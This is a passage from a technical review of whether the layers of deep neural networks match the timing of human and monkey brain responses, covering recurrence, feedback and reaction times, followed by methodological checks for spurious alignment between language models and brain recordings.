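A layer–latency correlation reduces each layer's match with the brain to a single moment, so it can be high even when the network cannot reproduce how the brain response unfolds. Recordings show that brain areas respond at the same time, take longer over some pictures than others, and receive information back from later areas. Ordinary feedforward networks do none of this. Recurrent networks can do some, but researchers then have to decide how many milliseconds each recurrent step represents.

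### Brain areas overlap and keep responding

A feedforward layer computes its activations for a photograph once, whereas brain areas keep processing the same picture for hundreds of milliseconds. In *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics of the human visual system*, Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019) recorded MEG from 15 people who viewed 92 pictures of faces, bodies, animals and objects for half a second each. Using scans of each person's brain, they estimated separate signals for early, intermediate and high-level visual areas. The high-level group includes the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where activity distinguishes whole objects. For each group, they built a dissimilarity matrix every 2 ms and calculated how much of it different properties of the pictures explained.

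In the high-level areas, the contribution of simple features such as edges peaked at about 100 ms, the difference between faces and other pictures at about 130 ms, and the difference between animate and inanimate things at about 160 ms. A single latency for these areas would not show that sequence. The areas also overlapped in time, since the contribution of simple features peaked at about 100 ms in the early areas too, and the difference between faces and other pictures peaked at about 130 ms in all three groups of areas.

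Some of this overlap could be an artefact, because MEG can attribute one area's signal to another. Kietzmann and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing large areas that lie far apart. Recordings from electrodes inside the cortex mostly avoid it, and they also show a changing response within one area. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream* (2019), Kar, Kubilius and colleagues trained programs to recognise objects from IT activity in monkeys. Programs trained on activity from around 100 to 130 ms did not work on later activity.

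In *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components*, Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) used two small vision networks to reanalyse MEG recordings of brain responses to the 92 pictures. The networks' layers together explained part of the early areas' response from 60 to 638 ms after the picture appeared, and part of the intermediate areas' response for most of the time between 62 and 610 ms. The two matches began only 2 ms apart, and both were still present after the picture disappeared.

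When people listen to a story, brain areas also differ in how much of the past affects their response. The auditory cortex responds reliably to individual words even when their order is scrambled, whereas some parietal and frontal areas respond reliably only when whole phrases or sentences are intact. In *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, Sarkar and Howard (2026) tested whether a network needs slower units in its later layers to reproduce this. They gave every layer the same range of memory durations and trained the network to classify sequences from an artificial language, in which three "letters" make a "word" and three "words" make a "sentence". They then scrambled the sequences in blocks of different sizes. The length of past input that affected a layer grew roughly exponentially with the layer's depth. Training on nested sequences can therefore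 produce this difference between stages without slower units in later layers. But they measured the length in symbols, so the result does not give a duration in seconds for any layer.

### Harder pictures take longer

AlexNet uses the same eight layers for an easy picture as for a hard one. Kar and colleagues tested whether the brain needs more time for pictures that such a network gets wrong. Two monkeys saw each of 1,320 pictures, which showed ten kinds of object, for 100 ms and then chose which of two objects the picture contained. 88 people did the same task. The researchers selected 266 "challenge" pictures, which the monkeys recognised much better than AlexNet did, and 149 "control" pictures, on which the monkeys and AlexNet performed about equally well.

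The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex and trained a separate program on each 10 ms of activity to identify the object. A picture's solution time is when the programs become as accurate as the monkeys. The median was 115 ms for control pictures and 145 ms for challenge pictures. IT neurons started responding to the two sets only 0.17 ms apart, so the extra 30 ms did not come from a delay on the way to IT cortex. Reaction times to the challenge pictures were also longer, by about 12 ms in monkeys and 25 ms in people.

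Kar and colleagues cite earlier findings that the timing of IT responses also depends on low-level properties of a picture, such as its contrast and the position of the object. A network uses the same number of layers whatever the contrast or position. In Kar and colleagues' own pictures, however, contrast did not predict solution time (a rank correlation of −0.04). When they matched the low-level properties of the two sets and recorded again, a difference of about 24 ms remained. The delay for challenge pictures therefore seems to reflect how hard the object is to recognise.

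Neurons usually respond less to a picture they have just responded to, an effect called adaptation, whereas a trained feedforward network computes the same activations for the same picture every time. In MEG experiments, researchers show each picture many times and average the recordings, so the average may mix adapted and unadapted responses. Adaptation probably has little effect when many other pictures come between repetitions.

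AlexNet also predicted late IT activity much worse than early activity. Its second-to-last layer explained 44% of the explainable variation in IT responses between 90 and 110 ms, but less than 20% between about 150 and 200 ms. Kar and colleagues attribute the drop to recurrent processing, which AlexNet lacks. But they calculated the fit at each moment using only pictures whose solution time had not yet passed, so the late figures come mostly from hard pictures. They had selected many of these because AlexNet failed on them, which could explain part of the drop.

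More layers can make up for some of the missing processing. A recurrent layer that updates five times can be rewritten as five successive layers with the same weights. Networks with more than 20 layers explained 5.8 percentage points more of the late response than networks with eight. The pictures that these deeper networks still got wrong had even longer solution times in the monkeys. A recurrent version of CORnet also predicted late responses better than the eight-layer networks. Its first two passes better predicted early activity, and its third and fourth better predicted late activity. This is good evidence that AlexNet does too little processing, but a better prediction alone cannot show whether the brain does the rest with recurrence or more feedforward stages.

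Kar and colleagues tried to interrupt recurrence by showing a scrambled image immediately after each picture. This hurt recognition of challenge pictures more than control pictures when the picture lasted 167 ms or less, but the difference disappeared at 267 ms. The result fits the idea that challenge pictures need extra time. It is weaker evidence for recurrence specifically, because a second image could also disrupt slow feedforward processing.

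### Feedback brings new information to earlier areas

Kietzmann and colleagues found that the distinction between animate and inanimate things reached the human visual areas in reverse order. It peaked in the high-level areas at about 160 ms, vanished at around 200 ms, and then peaked in the intermediate areas at about 260 ms, all while the picture was still on the screen. In a feedforward network, information cannot pass from a later layer to an earlier one. The decoder in Al-Tahan and Mohsenzadeh's image-rebuilding network imitates a backward order by using additional forward layers.

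Kietzmann and colleagues looked for feedback more directly using Granger causality, which tests whether one area's past activity helps predict another area's present activity beyond what the second area's own past predicts. Forward influence emerged at around 70 ms. Influence from the intermediate to the early areas peaked just after 110 ms, and influence from the high-level to the intermediate areas peaked at around 140 and 260 ms. The method can wrongly show influence between two areas if a third area sends the same signal to both at different delays. Kietzmann and colleagues did not model this, but they argue that input from a lower area could not easily make influence appear in both directions.

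Hou, He and Zhang (2026), in *Differential destinations, dynamics, and functions of high- and low-order features*, separated feedback from direct input by showing objects away from the centre of gaze. Participants compared two unfamiliar objects that appeared for 100 ms on opposite sides of the point they were looking at. The part of V1 that handles the centre of gaze received no direct input from the objects, and its average activity did not rise, but fine patterns of fMRI activity there could be used to tell which of two categories the objects belonged to. This information was found near the surface of the cortex and deep within it, where feedback arrives, but not at the middle depth, where input from the eyes arrives.

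When the same kinds of object appeared at the centre of gaze and participants attended to something else, this part of V1 distinguished the objects' orientation but not their category. A simple visual difference between the categories is therefore unlikely to explain the first result. The comparison is imperfect because both the objects' position and the task changed.

Hou and colleagues used MEG to time the feedback. They trained a classifier on objects at one pair of positions and tested it on objects at another pair. Early visual cortex handles the two pairs in different places, so the classifier should work across pairs only if feedback brings the information to a shared place. It did work across pairs, but later than it did within a single pair. They estimate that feedback from later areas emerged at around 200 ms. However, MEG could not separate the centre of V1 from its surroundings,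 and signals from later areas may have leaked into the estimate. The fMRI result is stronger evidence for the feedback, but fMRI is too slow to time it.

Experiments that switch off a brain area provide more direct evidence that recurrence matters. Kar and DiCarlo followed up the monkey study by temporarily inactivating part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, as Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates* reports. Recognition suffered more for pictures whose object information normally emerges late in IT cortex, and IT activity lost object information only for those pictures. This supports a role for a loop through the prefrontal cortex and is hard to explain with extra feedforward stages inside the visual areas.

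### Recurrent networks fitted to human recordings

Kietzmann and colleagues also built networks to reproduce the changing MEG response. Their recurrent network has six layers, each of which receives input from the layer below, from itself and from the layer above:

*H*(τ, *n*) = [*B* · *H*(τ − 1, *n* − 1) + *L* · *H*(τ − 1, *n*) + *T* · *H*(τ − 1, *n* + 1) + *b*]₊

Here *H*(τ, *n*) is the activity of layer *n* at step τ. *B*, *L* and *T* are the learned weights for bottom-up, lateral and top-down input, *b* is a constant for each feature, and the brackets replace negative results with zero.

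The researchers compared this network with feedforward ones whose units could gradually build up their activity. In these "ramping" networks, a unit's only recurrent input is its own previous activity, multiplied by a non-negative weight that all units in the layer share. If a unit in the first layer receives a constant input of 1 and the weight is 0.5, its activity goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2 without falling. Lateral weights can be negative, so a unit's response can peak early and then drop, as many neural responses do. With a lateral weight of −0.5, the same unit would go from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.75.

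Training pushed the dissimilarity matrices of three of the layers towards those of the three groups of brain areas at each moment of the first 300 ms. The researchers trained the networks on 141,000 other photographs of the same kinds of thing. They then tested them on the original 92 pictures and compared the results with MEG sessions they had not used for training. The table shows how closely the networks' average dissimilarity between pictures rose and fell with the brain's.

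| Brain areas | Ramping feedforward | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| High-level | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The recurrent network also matched the full matrices significantly better in all three groups of areas. It recognised objects in new photographs 74% of the time, compared with about 64% for the ramping networks. Size is unlikely to explain these differences, because the recurrent network had 4.0 million parameters and the two ramping networks had 3.0 and 4.3 million.

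The networks were trained to reproduce the timing of brain responses, so these correlations do not show that recurrence naturally produces brain-like timing. The comparison with ramping networks is informative because they had the same training goal and did worse. The test recordings came from the same people viewing the same pictures, so the networks may not predict a new person's response as well. The experiment ruled out only one simple kind of feedforward dynamics, which is not enough to support the title's claim that recurrence is "required".

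### A network that predicts video

Networks not trained on brain data can also develop responses that change over time. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018), in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, studied a recurrent network that learns from unlabelled video. Each layer predicts its own input and passes the prediction errors upward. When an image suddenly appears, the predictions fail and the units respond strongly. As the predictions improve, the responses fall, even though the image stays the same. Neurons in the visual cortex often show a similar early peak and decline. After training on pairs of images in a fixed order, the network also responded less to an expected second image than to an unexpected one, as IT neurons do.

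The 2020 paper shows that prediction is enough to explain such time courses, but not that the brain uses it. Many circuits respond strongly at first and then less, including the unit with a negative lateral weight, which predicts nothing. Recordings from monkeys provide some independent support for prediction. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* connects the changing responses to unchanging pictures with errors that pass between visual areas.

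### How long a recurrent step lasts

At ten frames a second, each step of a video-predicting network lasts 100 ms, which is too long to capture the 30 ms difference in the timing of brain responses to Kar and colleagues' two sets of pictures. A still photograph has no frame rate, so researchers have to choose how long each step lasts.

Kietzmann and colleagues assumed that a signal takes 10 ms to pass from one modelled group of areas to the next, which they describe as consistent with the lowest estimates for the brain. Kar and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 to 15 ms per stage, based on the number of connections between V1 and IT cortex. At that rate, the extra 30 ms for challenge pictures would allow two or three more stages of processing. CORnet's five steps would cover only 50 to 75 ms. To cover the first 300 ms of a response, each step would have to last 60 ms, several times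 the anatomical estimate.

A match in milliseconds is much weaker evidence if researchers choose the duration of a network step after seeing the brain data. Suppose three layers of a recurrent network peak at steps 2, 3 and 5, and three brain areas peak at 100, 130 and 190 ms. Steps of 30 ms, with a starting delay of 40 ms, fit these peaks perfectly. If the areas had peaked at 100, 110 and 130 ms instead, steps of 10 ms and a starting delay of 80 ms would have fitted just as well. Only the relative size of the gaps between peaks tests the network here. Its second gap is twice its first for any step duration or delay, so it could not fit peaks at 100, 130 and 150 ms.

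Researchers also have to decide which connections take time. Kietzmann and colleagues describe two ways of counting steps in their network. In one, every connection takes one step. In the other, forward connections take no time, lateral connections take one step, and top-down connections take two. The calculations are equivalent, but layer 3 starts two steps after layer 1 in the first version and at the same time in the second. An apparent delay between layers can therefore result from how steps are counted.

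Other networks use rules that produce different timing. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) let forward connections take no time and lateral and top-down connections take one step each. A signal that goes up one layer and comes back takes one step in this network but two in Kietzmann and colleagues' network, or 10 ms rather than 20 ms if each step is 10 ms. The difference could matter for a claim about when feedback arrives.

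The number of steps a task needs also varies between networks. Butkus and colleagues trained more than a thousand networks with different penalties for the number of layers, filters per layer, and steps. Among the networks with at least 70% accuracy, those that no other network beat on all three resources used 2 to 6 layers and 1.1 to 4.9 steps. Dividing the time a person needs by the number of steps a network needs would therefore give a different step duration for each network.

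### Steps and human reaction times

Butkus and colleagues avoided the conversion to milliseconds by testing whether a network relies on more steps for pictures that people take longer to recognise. Their full network has six layers and runs for five steps, producing a guess at each. Its final answer is a weighted average of the five guesses, and the weights can differ between pictures. The "time used" is the average step number under those weights. For example, if step 1 has 80% of the weight and step 5 has 20%, the time used is 1.8 steps. Training penalised the use of later steps, so the network learned to rely on them mainly when they improved its answer.

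Across small photographs of animals and vehicles, the time the network used had a rank correlation of 0.30 with people's median reaction times, and 0.26 after the researchers controlled for picture difficulty. The network had never trained on human data. It also used more time when the researchers covered part of a picture, although its training had included no covered pictures. But it was slow to recognise horses, which people recognised quickly.

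The correlation is modest, accounting for about 9% of the variation in the ranks. Some of the rest is probably noise, since reaction times vary and include the time to press a button. The result suggests that people and the network need extra processing for some of the same pictures. The network always runs all five steps and only changes how much each step counts, so the result does not show that it stops earlier on easy pictures.

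### Spiking networks have a clock of their own

The units of a spiking network send brief pulses, as neurons do, and the timing of the pulses carries information. The latency of such a network can be measured in milliseconds without assigning a duration to each layer afterwards. In *Controlling the latency in temporal coded spiking models for neuromorphic datasets*, Gattepaille and Muzy (2026) trained spiking networks to recognise ten spoken words. Their best network had three hidden layers and was 94% accurate. It answered 1,477 ms after the start of the recording on average, far later than the visual responses described above.

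Most of the network's response time is the recording itself, which lasts one second. The network answered 477 ms after the recording ended, or about 250 ms after it when the researchers let it answer as soon as its confidence was high enough. The remaining delay builds up from layer to layer because the model shifts each layer's pulses later, so that every unit fires after the inputs it uses. The model calculates this shift for the strongest possible excitation with no inhibition, which exaggerates the delay at every layer.

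Gattepaille and Muzy therefore expected networks with more layers to be slower, but their results do not show this. At their most accurate settings in one experiment, networks with one, two and three hidden layers took 3,122, 2,341 and 1,663 ms. The deeper networks had narrower layers, and the limits on the delays were not the same in all three, so the comparison does not show that depth makes a network faster. Still, the number of layers does not reliably predict latency, even in a network with real pulse times.

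These milliseconds are also partly a design choice. The researchers could change the latency after training by limiting the delays, although this affected accuracy. The formula for a pulse time adds a unitless sum to a time, so the delay also depends on how much time one unit of that sum represents. Gattepaille and Muzy did not compare the network with brain recordings. A latency match between a spiking network and the brain would be informative only if the researchers had fixed these choices beforehand.

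### What the layers miss in late responses

Even when the timing is handled well, a network may lack the information that the brain uses late in its response. Jozwik and colleagues tested this by comparing network layers with visuo-semantic labels, words that people use to describe what they see. One group of people wrote descriptions of the 92 pictures, and another group checked which descriptions applied to each picture. The resulting labels comprised 119 features, such as "furry" or "ear", and 110 categories, such as "dog". The researchers built dissimilarity matrices from the labels and from the layers of two CORnet networks, one of which had recurrent connections within each modelled area.

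In the high-level areas, the networks explained a significant part of the response only from 182 to 270 ms, whereas the labels did so for most of the time between 96 and 658 ms. The labels explained more than the networks for much of the time between 146 and 488 ms. When the researchers combined the two, the networks added nothing significant to what the labels explained in these areas. In the early areas, the networks explained more than the labels from 66 to 128 ms and again for parts of the period after 422 ms.

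The labels' advantage came from those for object parts and everyday categories, such as "dog" rather than "organism" or "great dane". The larger number of labels is unlikely to fully explain this advantage, because Jozwik and colleagues tested all predictions on pictures left out of the fitting. But the labels come from human recognition, so they describe what the brain response distinguishes without explaining how the brain makes those distinctions.

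Recurrence within each area was not enough for this network, but the result does not show that feedforward networks in general lack the missing information. Both networks were small and learned 1,000 categories that include rare dog breeds but not "face" or "animal". Larger networks with other training, such as DINOv3, might close some of the gap. *Recurrent connectivity supports higher-level visual and semantic object representations in the brain* (von Seth, Nicholls and colleagues, 2023) also combines a vision network with a model of meaning, and links these later stages of recognition to recurrent connections between brain areas.

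### Differences in the network and in the comparison

A different network can reduce some of these mismatches. Others would remain with any network, because they come from how researchers record brain activity or assign times to a network.

| Difference | Source | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A layer responds once, but a brain area's response keeps changing | Network | Recurrent connections |
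| Easy and hard pictures pass through the same number of layers | Network | A number of steps that depends on the picture |
| Early layers receive nothing from later ones | Network | Top-down connections |
| Repeated pictures always produce the same activations | Network | Memory of earlier input, as in video prediction |
| Layers miss object parts and categories in late responses | Probably the network | Other training images and goals, though Jozwik and colleagues did not test this |
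| A recurrent step has no duration | Comparison | Choosing the duration before seeing the brain data |
| The delay between layers depends on how researchers count steps | Comparison | One counting rule for all the networks compared |
| MEG mixes signals from different brain areas | Comparison | Recordings from inside the cortex |
| A single peak latency hides changes within an area | Comparison | Comparing the whole time course |

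## Checking that a timing match is not an artefact

A match between a network's timing and the brain's may have nothing to do with shared processing. The stimulus may impose the same order on both systems, or the analysis may produce a strong correlation from a few similar layers. An analyst would usually start by checking whether an untrained network gives the same result, because that check could make the others unnecessary.

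### Untrained networks

If an untrained network's layers follow the timing of the brain response as well as the trained network's do, the match comes from the network's design or the stimulus rather than from learning. The vision networks pass this check because their untrained versions gave negative correlations between layer and latency.

One untrained network with random weights is too few for a fair comparison, because results can vary between copies. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found the layer in each of ten untrained copies of GPT-2 XL that best predicted fMRI responses to short written passages. In one experiment, this was the input layer in six copies, the next layer in three and layer 19 in one. An analyst should therefore calculate the layer–latency correlation for many untrained copies and check that the trained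 network's value lies outside their range.

Untrained language models can predict brain activity surprisingly well. In a 2021 study of 43 models, Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer design itself might make a model more brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the length of each sentence and its position in the passage, which accounted for 98% of the untrained model's predictive success in one experiment and 100% in the other.

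An untrained GPT-2 XL encodes sentence length by accident. A function in its first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. The researchers added up these outputs for all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences tend to have larger totals. If each word contributes 0.1 on average, a ten-word sentence adds up to 1 and a twenty-word sentence to 2. The model also encodes each word's position in the text, so sentences at the same point in different passages get similar activations.

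### Simple features of the stimulus

Trained networks also encode simple features, such as word length, that could produce a timing match. A few hundred milliseconds after a word starts, only the long words are still being spoken, so word length alone may predict brain activity best at that point. If a model's late layers track word length more closely than its early layers do, they could match later brain activity whatever else they contain.

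To catch this, the analyst first fits an encoding model with the simple features alone, then adds the layer and measures the improvement at each delay:

Δ*R*²(*t*) = *R*²(features + layer, *t*) − *R*²(features, *t*)

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in the brain signal that a model predicts on held-out data. The peak time of the improvement is a better estimate of the layer's latency than the peak time of the original curve.

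The same subtraction shows how much of a layer's success the simple features can explain. Suppose a layer alone predicts 5% of the variation, the features alone predict 4%, and the two together predict 6%. The layer adds 2 points beyond the features, so the features can account for the other 3 of its 5 points, or 60%.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, 2026) applied this calculation to the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues used. Their simple features were the position of a word or sentence in the text, the number of words per brain sample and, for one dataset, word vectors that ignore context. These features accounted for over 85% of what trained GPT-2 XL explained in fMRI recordings of people reading passages, over 80% in ECoG recordings of people reading single sentences, and nearly 100% in fMRI recordings of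 people listening to stories. Adding GPT-2 XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions for only about 3.4% of the fMRI locations in the passage data and 4.7% of the ECoG electrodes.

The predicted brain activity may still be related to language. Hadidi and colleagues point out that activity at many of the ECoG electrodes rises over the course of a sentence as its meaning builds up, so word position may partly stand in for meaning. They also measured how well layers predict brain activity, not when, so their results do not refute any correlation between layer and latency, but they show that position and word rate belong among the features to subtract.

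### Noise ceilings

Without a noise ceiling (the highest score possible given the noise in the recordings), an analyst may mistake the time when the recording is clearest for the time when a layer matches best. Suppose the ceiling is 0.4 at 100 ms and 0.2 at 200 ms, and a layer reaches 40% of the ceiling at 100 ms and 70% at 200 ms. The raw scores are 0.16 and 0.14, so the curve peaks at 100 ms, although the layer captures a larger share of the reliable response at 200 ms.

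The noise ceiling is the same for every layer, so it is unlikely to create a false order among the layers' peaks. It can hide a real order, though, because it pulls all the peaks towards the time when the recording is clearest. Dividing each score by the ceiling at the same time point corrects for this. The analyst should leave out times when the ceiling is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number turns noise into tall peaks.

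A score at the ceiling does not prove that the match is real. Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL explained 100% of the explainable variation in one dataset, but they divided their data in a way that let a model with no knowledge of language do just as well.

### Held-out stimuli

A test on held-out data is too easy if those data resemble the training data for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. Brain signals change slowly, especially in fMRI, so recordings made a few seconds apart are similar whatever the person is reading. A shuffled split might put sentences 1, 2 and 4 of a passage in the training set and sentence 3 in the test set. A model can then predict the response to sentence 3 by averaging the responses to its neighbours. A contiguous split avoids this problem by holding out the whole passage.

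Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline that exploits only this weakness. It gives each sentence a list of numbers that resembles only the lists of nearby sentences in the same passage. With two passages of three sentences each, the first sentence might get (1, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) and the last (0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1). The lists contain no information about the words. In a later analysis by Hadidi and colleagues, GPT-2 XL did not significantly outperform this baseline on any of the three datasets with shuffled splits. With contiguous splits, the baseline necessarily fell to zero, and GPT-2 XL scored lower than before but significantly above the baseline.

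The choice of split can also reverse the ranking of a network's layers. In the passage data, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers scored best with shuffled splits, and its middle layers scored best with contiguous splits. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the words in a sentence. The ranking changed less in the ECoG data, where the correlations were 0.52 to 0.61. The effect on peak times is unknown, but it would be unwise to order layers in time using scores whose ranking can reverse.

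In a signed review of the preprint (*Open reviews*, 2025), Nastase accepts the criticism of shuffled splits but warns against applying it to the whole field. He lists many studies that used contiguous splits, including all his work with Hasson's group, which compared GPT-2 XL with ECoG recordings of the podcast. He also objects that the three datasets are small and unusual. They cover ten, five and five people, and two use short passages or isolated sentences. Studies with about 100 people have found that models that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better, a result that disappeared in the reanalysis.

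Nastase uses the method he is defending, but the evidence supports him on how common the mistake is. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one of them had used shuffled splits. Their published article limits its conclusions to the three datasets, and its title is milder than the preprint's, which called the alignment an "illusion".

Contiguous splits are only a minimum. Nastase suggests stricter tests, such as holding out an entire story or making sure no word appears in both the training and test sets. The second test prevents a regression from learning the brain's response to "monkey" in one part of a story and reusing it in another. A language model's activations also depend on earlier text, so the analyst should restart the model's context at the boundary between the two sets.

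### Other measures of similarity

A result may depend on how the analyst measures similarity. For the speech-generating networks, taking absolute values of the waveform alone reversed the direction of the latency difference. In the passage data, Hadidi and colleagues compared language models that read only earlier words with models that use the words on both sides. The first group predicted brain activity significantly better in 51% of the comparisons when the researchers represented each sentence by its last token, but in under 10% when they averaged or summed all the tokens.

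A layer can also score well because its activity varies in more independent ways, which gives a regression more distinct signals to fit to the brain data. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) proposes that this property, called intrinsic dimension, explains why middle layers predict the brain best. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* disputes this because intrinsic dimension did not reproduce the pattern across layers in Mandarin, English and French. Compressing every layer to the same number of values reduces the problem. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) reports that correlations between language models and fMRI remained after such compression and under several new measures of similarity.

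Sexton and Love (2022) argue in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface* that if a layer corresponds to a brain area, the area's activity should be able to replace the layer's activations. They fitted a linear translation from brain activity to the activations of a layer in VGG-16, a 16-layer vision network. They then fed translated activity for new pictures into that layer and checked whether the rest of the network recognised the objects.

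In two sets of human fMRI recordings, every visual area worked best when connected to a late layer, including V1, the first visual area in the cortex. Sexton and Love found the same for two areas in monkeys, V4 and IT, using recordings from inside the brain. When they analysed the monkey data with an ordinary encoding model, they found the usual pattern, in which earlier areas match earlier layers, so the difference comes from the method. Most of an early area's activity may follow simple features, while a small part carries enough information about the object to drive the network.

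Sexton and Love suggest that this information reaches early areas through feedback. They divided the monkey recordings into 10 ms steps. At first, overall activity in V4 helped predict later activity in IT, but for information about the object, the initial influence ran from IT to V4.

One objection is that early layers need very detailed input, which brain recordings may not provide. Sexton and Love reply that a claim of correspondence requires data good enough to support it. They also fed the network compressed versions of the pictures, which worked best at the earliest layers, so the method is not biased against early layers in principle. But the compressed pictures kept 1,200 values with no measurement noise, whereas fMRI is noisy and blurs fine detail, so this control does not show that early layers would do well with input as poor as fMRI. The late-layer result is good evidence that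 early brain areas contain some object information, but weaker evidence that these areas do not correspond to early layers.

Methods that measure shared activity still find the usual order. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) matched each small volume of the visual cortex to its most similar layer and found that early areas matched early layers in all the models tested. But networks don't automatically show this pattern to the same degree. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) measured it in 29 vision networks and found that those with better object recognition tended to show it less.

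### Uncertainty on the peak

Even a valid similarity measure gives an uncertain latency, because similarity curves are nearly flat around their peaks. For example, a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 40 ms drops only 3% within 10 ms of its peak. If noise moves each point by about that much, the measured peak can easily be 10 ms off, which is enough to reverse the apparent order of two layers.

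To measure the uncertainty, the analyst randomly resamples both the participants and the stimuli, allowing repeats, then recalculates every curve, every peak and the layer–latency correlation, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The range of the middle 95% of the results estimates how much they would change with other people and stimuli. For continuous speech, the analyst should resample blocks of several seconds rather than single words, because neighbouring words share much of the same brain signal.

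Resampling participants works poorly when there are very few. The MEG study of 22 language models by Raugel and colleagues had three participants, and drawing three people from them with replacement gives only ten different samples. In such cases, reporting the correlation for each person is more informative.

### Two stages that look like five

A result can pass all of these checks and still be misleading about the number of processing stages that the brain and the network share. In this constructed example, the brain has only two stages. One produces a Gaussian similarity curve that peaks at 100 ms and the other a Gaussian curve that peaks at 160 ms, both with a standard deviation of 40 ms. A network has five layers, each of which mixes the two stages. If *w* is the weight of the late stage, a layer's similarity to the brain at time *t* is

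*S*(*t*) = (1 − *w*) exp(−(*t* − 100)² / 3200) + *w* exp(−(*t* − 160)² / 3200)

where 3200 is 2 × 40². The weights of the five layers are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

The peak is where the early curve falls as fast as the late curve rises. For the second layer at 107.5 ms, the early curve falls at 0.75 × (7.5 / 1600) × 0.98 ≈ 0.0035 per millisecond and the late curve rises at 0.25 × (52.5 / 1600) × 0.42 ≈ 0.0035 per millisecond, so the peak is at about 107.5 ms. The table also shows the effect of averaging each curve over a moving window of 200 ms.

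| Layer | Weight of the late stage | Peak | Peak after 200 ms averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| 2 | 0.25 | 107.5 ms | 119 ms |
| 3 | 0.5 | 130 ms | 130 ms |
| 4 | 0.75 | 152.5 ms | 141 ms |
| 5 | 1 | 160 ms | 160 ms |

The rank correlation between layer and latency is 1, and the ordinary correlation is 0.98. Nothing in this brain happens at 130 ms in particular, but a researcher might wrongly conclude from these correlations that the brain goes through five stages in the same order as the network.

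The example is realistic for dissimilarity matrices. If a layer's matrix is a weighted sum of an early and a late matrix, its covariance with the brain's matrix is the same weighted sum of their covariances. Turning the covariance into a correlation changes the height of the layer's curve but not the time of its peak.

The two stages merge into a single moving peak because they are close together. If two Gaussian curves of equal width peak no more than two standard deviations apart, their sum has one peak, whatever their weights. Here the limit is 80 ms and the separation is 60 ms. If the late stage peaked at 220 ms instead, layers 1 and 2 would both peak within about half a millisecond of 100 ms, and layers 4 and 5 would peak equally close to 220 ms. Layer 3 would have two equal peaks, and the analyst would see two groups instead of a steady progression.

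Wide smoothing windows make the problem worse. Averaging over 200 ms raises the limit from 80 ms to about 200 ms, so stages much further apart can merge. It also spaces the peaks in the table more evenly, which makes two stages look even more like five. Averaging reduces noise, but it also flattens the top of each curve, which makes the peak harder to locate. One 25 ms step from the peak, the original curve has fallen by 18% and the averaged one by only 2%. Goldstein and colleagues used a 200 ms window for the podcast recordings, so their peak times may be affected.

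The analyst has to look at the whole curves to tell two stages from five. With two stages, layer 3's curve is a weighted sum of the curves for layers 1 and 5, and its standard deviation is 50 ms instead of 40 ms. With five real stages of equal width, layer 3's curve would be as narrow as the others, and the best weighted sum of the outer curves would reach only 0.84 at 130 ms, where the real curve reaches 1. The analyst can detect this difference only if the noise is well below 16% of the peak, which is hard to achieve when similarity scores are often around 0.1.

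Another test is to add layer 3 to an encoding model that already contains layers 1 and 5. If the brain has a separate middle stage that layer 3 captures, predictions should improve most at around 130 ms. If layer 3 is only a mix of layers 1 and 5, predictions should not improve.

Anyone examining the curves from the podcast study should use the corrected figure. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Author Correction* that the original article displayed the coloured plots for the four brain areas incorrectly, but that this did not affect the results.

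### Neighbouring layers are not independent

Researchers often test a layer–latency correlation by shuffling the layer labels many times and counting how often the shuffled order gives an equally high correlation. In the example with five layers, only one of the 120 possible orders is perfect, so the test gives a *p*-value of about 0.008. But the five latencies depend only on the peak times of the two stages. Even if those times had nothing to do with the network, the late stage would peak later half the time, and all five layers would then be in perfect order, so the true probability of getting this result by chance is 0.5.

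The error grows with the number of layers. Suppose a 48-layer network consists of four blocks of 12 nearly identical layers, and the blocks' latencies are evenly spaced. The four blocks fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. When they do, the correlation across all 48 layers is 0.97, and 100,000 random shuffles of the layers would almost certainly never produce one that high.

Shuffling fails because it separates neighbouring layers. These layers have similar activations, so real latencies drift gradually with depth, and a gradual drift in either direction produces a strong correlation. Shuffled latencies change abruptly from one layer to the next, so they rarely produce a strong correlation.

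Goldstein and colleagues shuffled the layers of GPT-2 XL 100,000 times and found *p*-values below 0.0001 in the inferior frontal gyrus and the anterior superior temporal gyrus. The test also gave a *p*-value below 0.02 in the middle superior temporal gyrus, where they had seen no obvious order. They report that groups of layers peaked at the same delay and suggest that the recordings may have been too coarse to separate them, or that the brain's transitions do not line up with all 48 layers. In either case, there are fewer independent latencies than the number used in the test.

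### Better null models

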